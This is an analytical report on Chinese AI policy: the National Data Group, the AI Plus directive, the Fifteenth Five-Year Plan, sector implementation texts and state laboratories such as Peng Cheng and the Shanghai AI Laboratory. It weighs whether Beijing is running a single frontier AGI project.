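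Trivium China connects the speech to a dispute over Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Nvidia had restarted production after orders from Chinese customers, but the American commerce secretary said it had sold none in China. Trivium China says Beijing is keeping the chips out and calls this a huge mistake, because it protects Chinese chipmakers at the expense of model developers who are already short of computing power. If that is right, it is some evidence against a single frontier project, because a leadership that wanted the most capable model as soon as possible would have a strong reason to let the chips in, at least for its own training run. The inference is loose, because the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, attributed the lack of sales to Nvidia's demand for nonrefundable payment in advance, and a state project might avoid American chips anyway to avoid depending on them.

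In July Ding spoke to the members of China's two national academies. He called for using the new system for mobilizing resources nationwide (the English rendering of the whole-nation system) and separately urged scientists to use AI in their research. He did not connect the two in Xinhua's summary of the speech, *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). The same article omits his commission title, which Xinhua had used in January. Xinhua could have dropped the title from a short English news item for many reasons, and only a run of such omissions in Chinese reports would suggest that his role had changed.

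### National Data Group

The newest of these bodies is a company, China National Data Group. Ding unveiled its nameplate on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city about 100 kilometres southwest of Beijing to which the government is moving state companies from the capital. According to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*, the State Council approved the company, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which holds the central government's shares in its companies, acts as owner on the council's behalf. It is the hundredth company in the commission's portfolio. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 (2026) names Jian Qin as chairman and Chen Ronghui as general manager.

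The company's main business is developing data and putting it to use, and its official aims include supporting AI development. According to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, the National Data Administration writes the rules and supervises, while the company operates in the market. Preparations took more than a year. China already had over 100 data companies, covering nearly all the provinces. The local companies handle public data in their own areas, while the new one is to work across regions and industries.

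am730 gives an example of the business. A city's traffic records could help a navigation app predict jams, help a carmaker train a self-driving system, and help a developer decide where to put a shopping centre. One dataset serves many paying customers, some of whom build AI. This is closer to a utility than to a laboratory, and it mostly supports diffusion. Large models do need good data, so a single frontier project would also benefit from the company, but so would every rival of that project.

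IT Home expects the company's work to include scheduling computing power. This would matter for the test of authority over compute if the company could reassign other owners' machines to a designated model, but nothing published so far gives it that power. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026), Ding told the company to speed up data infrastructure and work on core technologies. He also called on departments to support it and on other companies to cooperate, which is encouragement rather than an order.

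The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) noted that National Data Group's specific projects and the terms on which others will get access to the data were not public. Inc. Russia (2026), drawing on Reuters, added that the company's finances were also undisclosed. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether the company is a large new supplier of training data or mainly a new owner for work already under way.

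### Whether AI has a command body of its own

Neither the 2023 plan nor the launch of National Data Group created a central commission, ministry or command office specifically for AI, and Ding announced none in the 2026 speeches that Xinhua and Trivium China summarized. The highest body clearly responsible for AI is still a commission that covers all of science. A dedicated AI body could nonetheless have existed by December 2026, because the Party can create one without it appearing as a new institution. The 2023 reform put a Party commission's office inside an existing ministry, and an AI office could begin the same way, as a second title for a vice minister or as part of the work of a department identified only by a number.

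## The AI Plus directive and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

China has no publicly visible command body for AI, so the best public guides to what its leaders want from the technology are the State Council's Document No. 11 of August 2025, known as the AI Plus opinions, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030. The government released the plan's outline on 13 March 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Some analysts read these documents as evidence of a drive for AGI, while others read them as a plan to put AI into factories, clinics and county offices.

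The AI Plus label originated below the level of the central government. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, companies and officials spent years attaching "AI+" to schools, hospitals and traffic lights. Shanghai built a pilot zone around the idea in 2019, Beijing's city government took it up in 2020, and it reached the premier's annual work report in 2024. Ordinary industrial policy in China often develops this way, with the central government adopting what localities have already tried, whereas the nuclear programme began with a secret decision by the top leadership.

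### Six fields and an adoption target

The State Council (2025) wants AI used in six fields. These are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. The tasks include crop breeding, virtual teachers, companionship for the elderly, public tenders, and the monitoring of carbon markets. Philosophers are also to explore new ways of working with AI. Science comes first on the list, and its tasks include "large-scale scientific models" and faster discoveries, but AI's role in them is mostly as a tool for other sciences.

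The AI Plus directive's numerical targets all measure use. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach a "penetration rate" of 70 percent in 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It does not define penetration, so 70 percent could be a share of people, companies or devices sold. For 2035 it gives no figure and says only that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society development".

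In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin institute MERICS, Arcesati regards these figures as aspirations and notes that some observers see them as signals to officials and companies about where to put their efforts. That reading is probably right, since nobody can hold an official to a percentage of an unspecified total. But the target directs effort toward adoption. The State Council set no goal for how capable Chinese models should be or how much computing power should go into training them.

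### Models, clusters, open source and state capital

After the six fields, the AI Plus directive lists eight kinds of support: models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, open source, talent, policy and finance, and security. Most of them would help any AI company, but a few passages relate closely enough to frontier development to deserve a careful reading.

On models, the State Council backs basic theory, new architectures and "multi-path technology exploration", meaning that developers should try several technical routes. It also calls for a system to assess what models can do. The phrase "multi-path technology exploration" is weak evidence by itself that the government has not settled on a single project. A government that had done so would have less reason to ask for several routes, but teams within one project could also try different designs.

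The sentence on computing clusters is the most suggestive of mobilization in the document, because training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working together as one machine. The State Council asks for faster breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" cluster technology and for engineers to put it into practice, but it does not tell anyone to build a cluster or specify a site, owner, size or date. The rest of the item covers matching supply with demand, standard cloud services, and computing power that is cheap and "accessible to all", so the item as a whole describes a utility with many customers.

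The State Council devotes one item of the AI Plus directive to open source. It wants communities that share models, tools and datasets, and it encourages universities to count open-source work toward students' credits and the recognition of teaching staff. Rivals at home and abroad can use a published model, so publishing would make little sense in a project meant to give the state sole control of the best one. However, the economist Martin Chorzempa points out in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the Five-Year Plan does not stop companies such as Alibaba from moving toward closed models.

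The passage on state capital treats the state as an investor. It calls for better ways to evaluate state-owned capital's AI investments and manage their risks, for "patient" long-term money, and for mechanisms that share risk and let investors exit. The provision for exit distinguishes this role from ownership of a national project. The item on talent likewise supports companies that use shares and stock options to attract and keep staff, whereas in 1961 the nuclear ministry got its specialists through an order to their employers.

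### No accountable lead and no budget

The closing section on implementation is one short paragraph. The State Council affirms the Party's leadership, assigns the NDRC to strengthen "overall coordination", and tells regions and departments to adapt the work to local conditions. None of the fourteen numbered items names a responsible ministry. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which can designate national research projects, does not appear.

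The document specifies no sums of money. The State Council promises more financial and fiscal support for AI in general and says government procurement should play its full role, but it leaves the amounts to others. The ultra-large clusters, the research on model architectures and the work on AI chips have no named owner, deadline or budget.

Officials may have divided up this work in an internal document, and funding usually comes later in the Chinese policy process. The gaps show that the opinions did not themselves set up a frontier project. One could still have followed, and its first public traces might be in the ministries' implementation texts.

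### How energy and manufacturing officials turned it into tasks

The first implementation document covered energy. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration jointly issued the *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) two weeks after Document No. 11. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) followed in late December and went online on 7 January 2026.

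| | Energy | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | NDRC and National Energy Administration | MIIT, NDRC and six other bodies |
| Models by 2027 | Five or more specialized models in deep use | Three to five general-purpose models in deep use, plus models for every industry |
| Companies by 2027 | No number | Two to three "ecosystem-dominating" firms; 1,000 benchmark firms |
| Other targets for 2027 | Ten or more demonstration projects, 100 uses, 100 technical standards | 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses |
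| Who must act | Local energy authorities and central state companies | Ministries, local governments and companies, through a joint mechanism |
| Money | Central funds through existing research programmes; outside capital | Existing funding channels; the national AI investment fund |

Officials can count most of these things, so the targets are much firmer than a penetration rate. The NDRC also uses stronger verbs than the State Council did. Local energy authorities and central state companies "must" set up working arrangements and speed up the use of AI in their areas. The work is practical and includes forecasting wind and solar output from the weather, running driverless trucks in open-pit coal mines, and predicting when power equipment will fail. The firmest commands in the AI Plus documents therefore apply to diffusion.

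The money comes from existing programmes. The NDRC refers to national science and technology megaprojects in energy and AI. ChinaTalk puts spending on an earlier AI megaproject at about $300 million and describes it as a way of funding dozens of small research projects rather than a central effort to build a large cluster. In manufacturing, MIIT relies on existing channels and the AI investment fund, and it encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" that lower companies' costs.

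Eight central bodies issued the manufacturing text, including the ministries of education and commerce, the cyberspace regulator, and the agency that owns the central state companies. The finance ministry is not among them, which fits a document that offers little new money. The science ministry, which kept the megaprojects and the national laboratories in 2023, is also absent. Its absence suggests that the text was not meant to direct frontier research, since that ministry is best placed to do so.

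### Why "three to five" counts against a single project

Chinese nouns do not mark singular and plural, so "models" or "clusters" in an English translation may reflect the translator's judgement. "Three to five general-purpose large models" is clearly plural because it gives a number. The ministries that run planning and industry expect several general models to be in use in Chinese factories in 2027, and they hope for two or three companies with global influence. If they had expected the leading developers to merge into one project by then, a target of one model, or at least a single supplier, would have made more sense.

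The target is limited evidence because it covers models in use, and a factory can keep running a model long after its developer has stopped trying to build a better one. The officials who wrote the target may also not have known about a secret training effort, and such an effort need not change either number. The target is much stronger evidence against an open merger of China's AI companies than against a smaller hidden project that leaves those companies alone.

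Small numbers also point to some concentration, since China has many more than three model developers. MIIT wants to pool resources behind a few very large firms, and it warns against "rat race" competition, the Chinese complaint about many similar companies fighting over the same market. To prevent this, it wants to guide companies toward complementary strengths. Officials could one day use that guidance to tell most developers to leave frontier models to one rival.

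For now, the same text also supports start-ups, business incubators and specialized small firms, and encourages foreign-invested companies to develop generative AI in China. MIIT describes an industry with a few dominant firms and thousands of smaller ones building on their models. This fits the interpretation in *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* (The Strategist, an Australian policy institute's publication), which compares AI Plus to China's support for electric vehicles. In that industry, the state pushed deployment until Chinese companies led the world market, without choosing a single carmaker.

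### AI in the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

The Central Committee published its recommendations for the plan in October 2025. In CSET's translation, the main passage on AI appears in an item on "Digital China", after data markets and the industrial internet. The Party wants breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It also calls for AI Plus across the economy in order to "seize the high ground in AI industrial applications". The Party often uses such military language about technology. Elsewhere, the recommendations list embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, as an industry of the future.

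AI features much more prominently in the March 2026 outline than in the Fourteenth Five-Year Plan of 2021. In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six, and notes that AI Plus now has its own action plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in the same forum that AI has gone from one priority among many to the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial change. AI safety also appears in a five-year plan for the first time, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

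The number of mentions is good evidence that AI matters more to the planners, but it is a poor guide to how they want to organize it. The Fourteenth Plan predates ChatGPT, so almost any new plan would have mentioned AI more often. AI Plus also raises the count because it attaches the term to one sector after another, whereas a single frontier project might take up only one sentence, or none.

Pei (2025), by contrast, finds the October recommendations similar in substance to those for the previous plan, with the same security-centred strategy that the Party adopted in 2020. Many of the specific measures were existing policies that had become more prominent. His view is compatible with Triolo's, because Pei compares whole strategies and Triolo looks at technology. AI has become a higher priority within the same overall strategy.

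One change in wording leans toward frontier development. In Document No. 11, the State Council asked for breakthroughs in ultra-large cluster technology, while the five-year plan, according to Triolo, "explores" building such clusters. This is a tentative step from research toward construction. The surrounding measures include government purchases of computing services, leasing, and lower costs for small companies, so the state appears mainly as a customer and a source of discounts.

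The plan also gives companies more say over state research. In EUCLERA's translation, companies leading national projects get more freedom to choose technical routes, pick partners and distribute funds. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, told DigiChina that the new plan devotes a chapter to strengthening companies' role in innovation, which the Fourteenth Plan called for only once. If the state started a frontier AI project, these rules would make it easier for a company to run it. The company would control how much project money each partner received, but the rules would not entitle it to a competitor's chips.

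The head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, said in March 2026 that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, The Strategist reports. The figure, which is not in the plan's text, is a forecast of the industries' size and does not commit the government to any spending.

### Which technologies get "extraordinary measures"

The plan's strongest language applies to technologies other than AI. The March outline keeps the six fields for which the October recommendations promised "extraordinary measures" (translated by EUCLERA as "unconventional measures"): integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. In both documents, the list is open-ended but does not name frontier AI models.

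AI's omission is more telling in the outline than it was in October, because the next section, on "strategic frontiers", lists AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The outline calls for stronger "strategic technology deployment" in these fields and a national list of critical and emerging technologies. It places AI with the long-term research priorities instead of the urgent bottlenecks.

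The plan's list of "basic software" consists of operating systems, databases, middleware, compilers, testing tools and cloud software, so the category does not appear to cover frontier models. Extraordinary measures do reach AI through its hardware, because the field of integrated circuits includes the chips that train AI models. The plan's box on AI research also begins with high-performance AI chips. A frontier project would badly need those chips, as would every other developer in the country.

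Even a place on the list would not create a single, unified project. The plan's methods for listed items include open competitions to solve posted problems, "race-track" selection in which teams compete, and prizes or subsidies awarded after the work is done. The plan also calls for improving a "special talent deployment mechanism for major tasks", which may be the closest thing in these chapters to a power to move engineers between employers. It does not explain how the mechanism works or whether it covers private companies.

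The contents of the AI box are modest compared with those of neighbouring boxes, which call for China to develop fault-tolerant quantum computers and a deep-sea space station, and to study the feasibility of a research station on the Moon. The AI box lists chips, software stacks, new model designs, research on interpretability and decision-making, and data security, but no specific model, facility or programme.

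The box on brain science contains a more ambitious research goal, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It deserves more attention than it gets in the debate over China's intentions, but it comes last in a list about brain function and brain disease and has no lead body or date. The goal also specifies one scientific approach, which may not be the one that produces the most capable model.

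### The case that Beijing is driving toward general AI

The best argument on this side comes from Johnson, who sees frontier research and wide use of AI as mutually supporting parts of one state-directed project. He argues that use brings in revenue and public support, while frontier breakthroughs give China control of the underlying technology. If he is right, a long list of AI uses in mining and farming does not show that Beijing has little interest in AGI. This is a fair correction to analysts who treat every mention of factories as evidence against frontier ambitions.

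The most important evidence in Johnson (2025), *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, is Xi's April 2025 instruction that AI development must make full use of the whole-nation system. Johnson concludes that AI has become a national project in which companies must follow Party-defined missions to get state support. He adds that a 2025 intellectual property plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute their patents and other rights to national pools.

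Xi's instruction to use the "whole-nation system" for AI made AI a higher priority, but it is less clear that it changed how the work is organized. Four months later, the State Council left the phrase out of Document No. 11. In the five-year plan, the phrase opens a chapter that covers fields ranging from chips to polar exploration. Johnson notes that official accounts credit the whole-nation system with both lunar exploration and Covid vaccines. The lunar effort is a single state programme, while several Chinese companies developed rival vaccines, so Xi could have meant either kind of arrangement for AI.

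Johnson's reading of the AI Plus opinions is weaker. He argues that by making agents and smart devices the basis of a future economy, the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But the opinions do not use the Chinese term for general AI. The State Council's examples of new smart devices are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home products and wearables, so a family that buys a new AI phone could count toward the target.

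Johnson forecast more prescriptive targets for both frontier capability and the deployment of agents. Planners have since become more exact about the use of AI, and the manufacturing text's goal of 1,000 agents by 2027 supports his forecast on agents. The frontier part of his forecast has yet to come true. Neither the manufacturing text nor the five-year plan's box on AI research sets a target for model capability, such as a test score or a date for matching a foreign rival.

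### The case that there is no concentrated push

In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic made the stronger case. The sceptic looks at what the bureaucracy did after a leader used an ambitious phrase. In spring 2023, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article explained the term by contrasting it with specialized AI. The article described systems that can do several tasks, and said they were at an early stage.

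The industry ministry's response was equally modest. It opened a funding round that listed general AI alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The data centres in that round were to have 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, far fewer than American clusters have. After DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the 2025 work report, the published version contained more language on AI Plus and on phones and computers with built-in AI.

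The believer's reply is partly persuasive. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". The believer also argues that China would build giant clusters if American export controls did not keep it short of chips. The sceptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them over many small, underused sites. That scattering is more useful evidence than any speech, and it suggests that nobody at the time had both the will and the authority to gather the chips in one place.

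Parts of the sceptic's case are now out of date. The debate took place before Document No. 11 and the new plan, and ChinaTalk warned that it reflected only that moment. The sceptic joked that AI Plus meant AI plus "literally anything but AGI", but the plan that adopted AI Plus also mentions general AI. ChinaTalk said it would change its verdict if it saw both a radical centralization of resources and a change of tone in public statements. The tone has shifted somewhat since then, but the plan and the sector documents do not centralize resources.

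Several other specialists think the state is working through incentives. Charles Sun of Yale told DigiChina that it is "not directing firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips" but making it profitable to follow state goals. For example, the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when officials compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. A company that ignores these incentives pays more and may lose contracts, but it can still train its own model.

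Diffusion has its own problems. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a Zhejiang University professor who finds the current integration of AI with other industries superficial, and it points to tight local budgets and weak venture capital. If AI Plus disappoints, Beijing could extend the deadlines as easily as turn to a frontier project.

### What "general AI" means in the plan

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian argues that the plan's term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can no longer safely be given its older translation, "general-purpose AI", because the plan treats it separately from general-purpose large models. One sentence of the plan encourages work on agents, embodied AI, "swarm intelligence" and systems that handle images and sound as well as text, and also calls for efforts to "explore pathways toward the development of" *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The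 next sentence promotes general-purpose large models, using a different Chinese term, alongside models for particular industries.

Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, disagrees in the DigiChina forum. She translates the term as general-purpose AI and takes "general" to describe the range of uses, whereas American definitions emphasize human-like intelligence. She notes that the premier's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. In her view, the goal is worth including in a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

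Qian is probably right about what the term means. General-purpose models already existed in China in March 2026, so officials had no need to explore pathways toward them. The term must refer to something more advanced, although the planners do not say how advanced. Costigan is right about urgency. "Explore" and "encourage" permit and endorse research without obliging anyone to deliver a result. The same planners use stronger language for urgent goals, such as the nearby promise of "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and machine tools.

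The sentence supports Johnson's case in a way the AI Plus opinions do not, because it treats general AI as a goal in a national document. But it sets no deadline, commits no money and names no responsible body, which supports the sceptics. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She traces the wording to scientists who had been making similar arguments for years. One of them, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. He thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. On her account, the idea is moving up from researchers to leaders rather than down as an order.

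Qian's last argument complicates both sides' positions, because Chinese laboratories can do frontier work without using the vocabulary that foreign analysts search for. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and it presented the research in terms of the state's AI Plus adoption targets. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American laboratories would describe both as steps toward AI that improves itself. Analysts would have missed both if they had counted mentions of AGI in official documents, and would have missed the Shanghai project if they had assumed that every AI Plus programme was about factories and phones.

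## The national laboratories: Peng Cheng, Shanghai and the Beijing institutes

A state laboratory would be an obvious host for a single frontier AI project if the central government did not want to give the work to a company. The main candidates are Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). They differ in rank, which affects who can give each laboratory orders and who funds it.

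### Where each institution ranks

National laboratories rank highest. The central leadership decides which ones exist, and the Central Science and Technology Commission plans their distribution. Below them are several hundred national key laboratories, each working on a narrower subject inside a university, institute or company. Provincial governments run provincial laboratories, often hoping that the central government will promote them. City-backed institutes are usually "new-type research and development institutions", which fall outside this ranking. They can take money from several sources and hire on contract at market salaries, whereas an ordinary state institute has a fixed quota of posts.

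Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng in 2018 as a provincial laboratory, and the central government later made it a national one. Its official field is network communications, so AI is only part of its work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 as a new-type institution backed by the city government. Shanghai also has a national laboratory, Pujiang, whose name often appears beside the AI laboratory's. The two probably overlap, but outsiders cannot easily tell how they divide staff and money.

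The city government backs both Beijing institutes. It and the science ministry supported BAAI's creation in 2018, with Peking and Tsinghua universities and several companies as partners. BIGAI followed in 2020, and Johnson reports that it has the support of Beijing's Party committee and government and of the science and education ministries.

| | Peng Cheng | Shanghai AI Laboratory | BAAI | BIGAI |
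|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | National laboratory | City-backed, with links to a national laboratory | City-backed | City-backed |
| Main backers | Central, Guangdong and Shenzhen governments | Shanghai government | Beijing government, science ministry | Beijing government, science and education ministries |
| Main partners | Huawei, Peking University | Universities | Peking and Tsinghua universities, companies | Peking and Tsinghua universities, a sister institute in Wuhan |
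| Staff | Own researchers and university scientists | Own researchers and visiting scholars | Own researchers and university scientists | Own researchers and university scientists |
| Compute | 4,096 Huawei chips in its 2020 cluster; current total unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Current budget | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The unclear entries matter, because a laboratory's budget and chips determine whether it could train a leading model without help.

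### Peng Cheng and the first large models on Huawei chips

In 2021 Huawei, Peng Cheng and Peking University trained PanGu-α, one of the first very large Chinese language models. According to their paper, it had up to 200 billion parameters. The team trained it with Huawei's MindSpore software on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, about half of Peng Cheng's cluster.

Peng Cheng also worked with Baidu on a 260-billion-parameter model later that year, and in 2023 it announced another 200-billion-parameter model of its own, PengCheng Mind. Huawei's 2023 paper on PanGu-Σ describes a larger model, with 1.085 trillion parameters, which the company trained on 512 Ascend chips without needing a bigger machine.

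The PanGu-α team had a state laboratory's machines, a company's engineers and chips, and a university's researchers, roughly the mix a national project would need. But nobody made Baidu or Alibaba stop training their own models, and Peng Cheng went on to work with Baidu. Training on Huawei chips was also slow to spread after this early start. In June 2025, RAND put the number of models trained on Huawei hardware at fewer than ten.

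### Shanghai's Intern models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most active model programme of the four, and most of its recent large models build on a company's work. *Intern-S1*, the first of its large science models, came out in mid-2025. The technical report, *Intern-S1* (2025), presents the model partly as a step toward artificial general intelligence. According to the model card, InternLM's *Intern-S1*, the team added its own component for reading images to Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and trained the combined model on 5 trillion more tokens (fragments of text or images).

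In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter "mixture of experts", which is a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it has 512 experts and uses eight at a time, or about 22 billion parameters. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the team copied the experts in Intern-S1 into a larger set, then trained the model on 6 trillion more tokens, letting the copies diverge. The team also sorted the experts into eight groups and had the model pick one from each, which spread the work evenly across the chips. The model was four times the size of Intern-S1, but training efficiency fell by only about 20 percent.

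That is skilled engineering, but the trillion-parameter model still descends from Qwen3. For the next generation, the team continued training from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to make a version with 35 billion parameters, according to InternLM's model card, *Intern-S2-Preview*. The larger version in the paper *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) has 397 billion parameters, exactly as many as Alibaba's biggest model in the paper's comparison, so it very probably started from Qwen3.5 as well.

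Most of the laboratory's own contribution comes after that starting point. For Intern-S2-Preview, the team trained one model to reason and another to carry out long tasks with tools, then combined their skills in a single model. The team trained the second model on software problems from public collections, including 80,000 terminal tasks from Nvidia.

In September 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory put two models, Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview, on the national supercomputing network. Atria Dawn Preview uses a 744-billion-parameter base model from the company Zhipu, according to *China Science Daily*'s *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026). Atria Dawn came first on five of 16 tests and second on three more. The laboratory lists a paper on the model with an ambitious subtitle, "The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence".

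The laboratory says Intern-S2 has also contributed to original mathematics. Global Times' *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem* reports that a team led by Xu Disheng, a visiting scholar at the laboratory, used it to prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a 1995 question about chaotic systems. The model searched the literature and tried many lines of proof, while the mathematicians chose which to pursue. Two Peking University teams then checked the proof formally. This is better evidence of ability than a test score, but it doesn't show how much of the work was the model's and how much the mathematicians'.

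The laboratory does not appear to be run as a project with one overriding goal. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, its director, Zhou Bowen, said that academic committees set scientific priorities and allocate resources, and that the laboratory backs risky proposals from young researchers (TV Santiago, *Laboratorio chino lanza plataforma de IA enfocada en la investigación*, 2026). If the leadership had ordered the laboratory to build the most capable model by a certain date, the committees would have less choice, though they could still decide smaller matters while most of the chips went to one training run.

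### The Beijing institutes and their partners in Wuhan

BAAI peaked early as a developer of giant models. Its WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021, one of the highest counts in the world. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, also co-founded Zhipu, the company whose model the Shanghai laboratory now builds on. RAND's 2025 list of example Chinese foundation models included seven from companies and only one, WuDao, from a public institution. Expertise moved from a state-backed institute to the private sector, and a national project would have to get it back from there.

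BIGAI is taking a different approach, based on its director Zhu Songchun's view that general intelligence needs "embodiment", meaning that an AI system learns by acting in a real or simulated environment rather than by training on ever more text. Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles to run the institute, uses the slogan "small data, big tasks". *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how a sister institute in Wuhan, led by Peking University, applied this idea in a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator combines public and personal data to model a society of millions, and officials could use it to test policies or monitor crowd movements. The first version was running by October 2024.

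The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also works in Wuhan. It worked with Huawei to develop Zidong Taichu, a family of models that can handle text, images and sound, and it leads a local institute that planned to employ 200 researchers.

Hannas and colleagues see these efforts as a possible route to general AI that foreigners overlook. They argue convincingly that Chinese scientists are trying several approaches and that state funders support them. In January 2025, for example, the National Natural Science Foundation included simulations like Wuhan's in its guide for research on general AI. But they also say the largest state-funded research blocs in the field are two separate groups, one around the Academy and the other around BIGAI and the universities. The state was funding competing approaches, which is inconsistent with a single project.

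The computing power was small too. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosted Zidong Taichu and served some 300 companies, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure uses the usual 16-bit arithmetic, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips would match it on paper. Two years later, the Zidong Taichu model that reached the supercomputing network had about 9 billion parameters and used a small Qwen model for language. It did well for its size on tests of spatial understanding, but it was not competing with the leading general models.

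The Academy pooled more of its own institutes for ScienceOne 100, a set of models for research that it released in April 2026. *China’s New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that draws on the *Global Times*, cites an Academy official who says dozens of institutes worked on it. The article credits the system with finding more than 11 new ways that particles decay. Pooling the institutes was easier than it would be for a national project because they all belong to the Academy, which needed no power over companies. The Academy shared the result openly.

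### Whether a state laboratory could lead now

The best available comparison comes from the Shanghai laboratory itself. *Intern-S2-Preview* compares the laboratory's 397-billion-parameter model with models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and with American models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | Alibaba Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Moonshot Kimi K2.7 Code | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
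|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.75 | 87.80 | 86.86 | 87.10 | 87.22 | 91.00 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2026) | 91.57 | 87.88 | 91.76 | 90.34 | 92.50 | 97.06 |
| Following complex instructions (AdvancedIF) | 74.44 | 75.49 | 73.83 | 76.17 | 75.76 | 79.78 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 49.11 | 46.35 | 47.53 | 43.49 | 51.97 | 56.21 |
| Automated research (ResearchClawBench) | 18.44 | 15.86 | 13.69 | 15.40 | 23.35 | 21.74 |
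| Designing crystal structures (MP20) | 67.88 | 6.15 | 6.75 | 8.40 | 1.50 | 16.75 |

On general tests, the Shanghai laboratory's model performs about as well as the companies' models and sometimes better. It is far ahead of all the others on crystal structures, probably because it was specially trained for them. The test comes with 27,136 training examples, and the other models are general ones. Zhipu's model is better at scientific programming and automated research, even though science is the laboratory's speciality.

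If the laboratory did start from Qwen3.5, comparing its results with the Alibaba column gives a rough measure of its contribution. The model gained about two points on general knowledge and four in mathematics, and became slightly worse at following instructions. The gains are real, but they do not show that the laboratory could train an equally good base model from scratch.

The laboratory's August comparison used an older Moonshot model, although the company had released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 (Global Times, *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*, 2026). Parameter counts are a poor measure of quality, but Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size of Intern-S1-Pro, and Moonshot says it used its own architecture.

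A common rule for roughly estimating training compute from published figures is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For the last stage of Intern-S1-Pro, that gives 6 × 22 billion × 6 trillion, or about 8 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly four times as much. The Intern-S1-Pro estimate leaves out the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3, the training of Intern-S1, and any later reinforcement learning. The laboratory may also have larger clusters than it needed for this run. Still, it did not need a training run on DeepSeek's scale to produce its trillion-parameter model.

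Other state-backed developers also build on companies' models. The largest of the Shanghai Innovation Institute's Nex-N2.5 models is built on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Together with Atria Dawn and the latest Zidong Taichu, it shows how far state research now depends on companies publishing their models. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu kept their best models to themselves, the state laboratories could not build on them unless the government made the companies hand them over.

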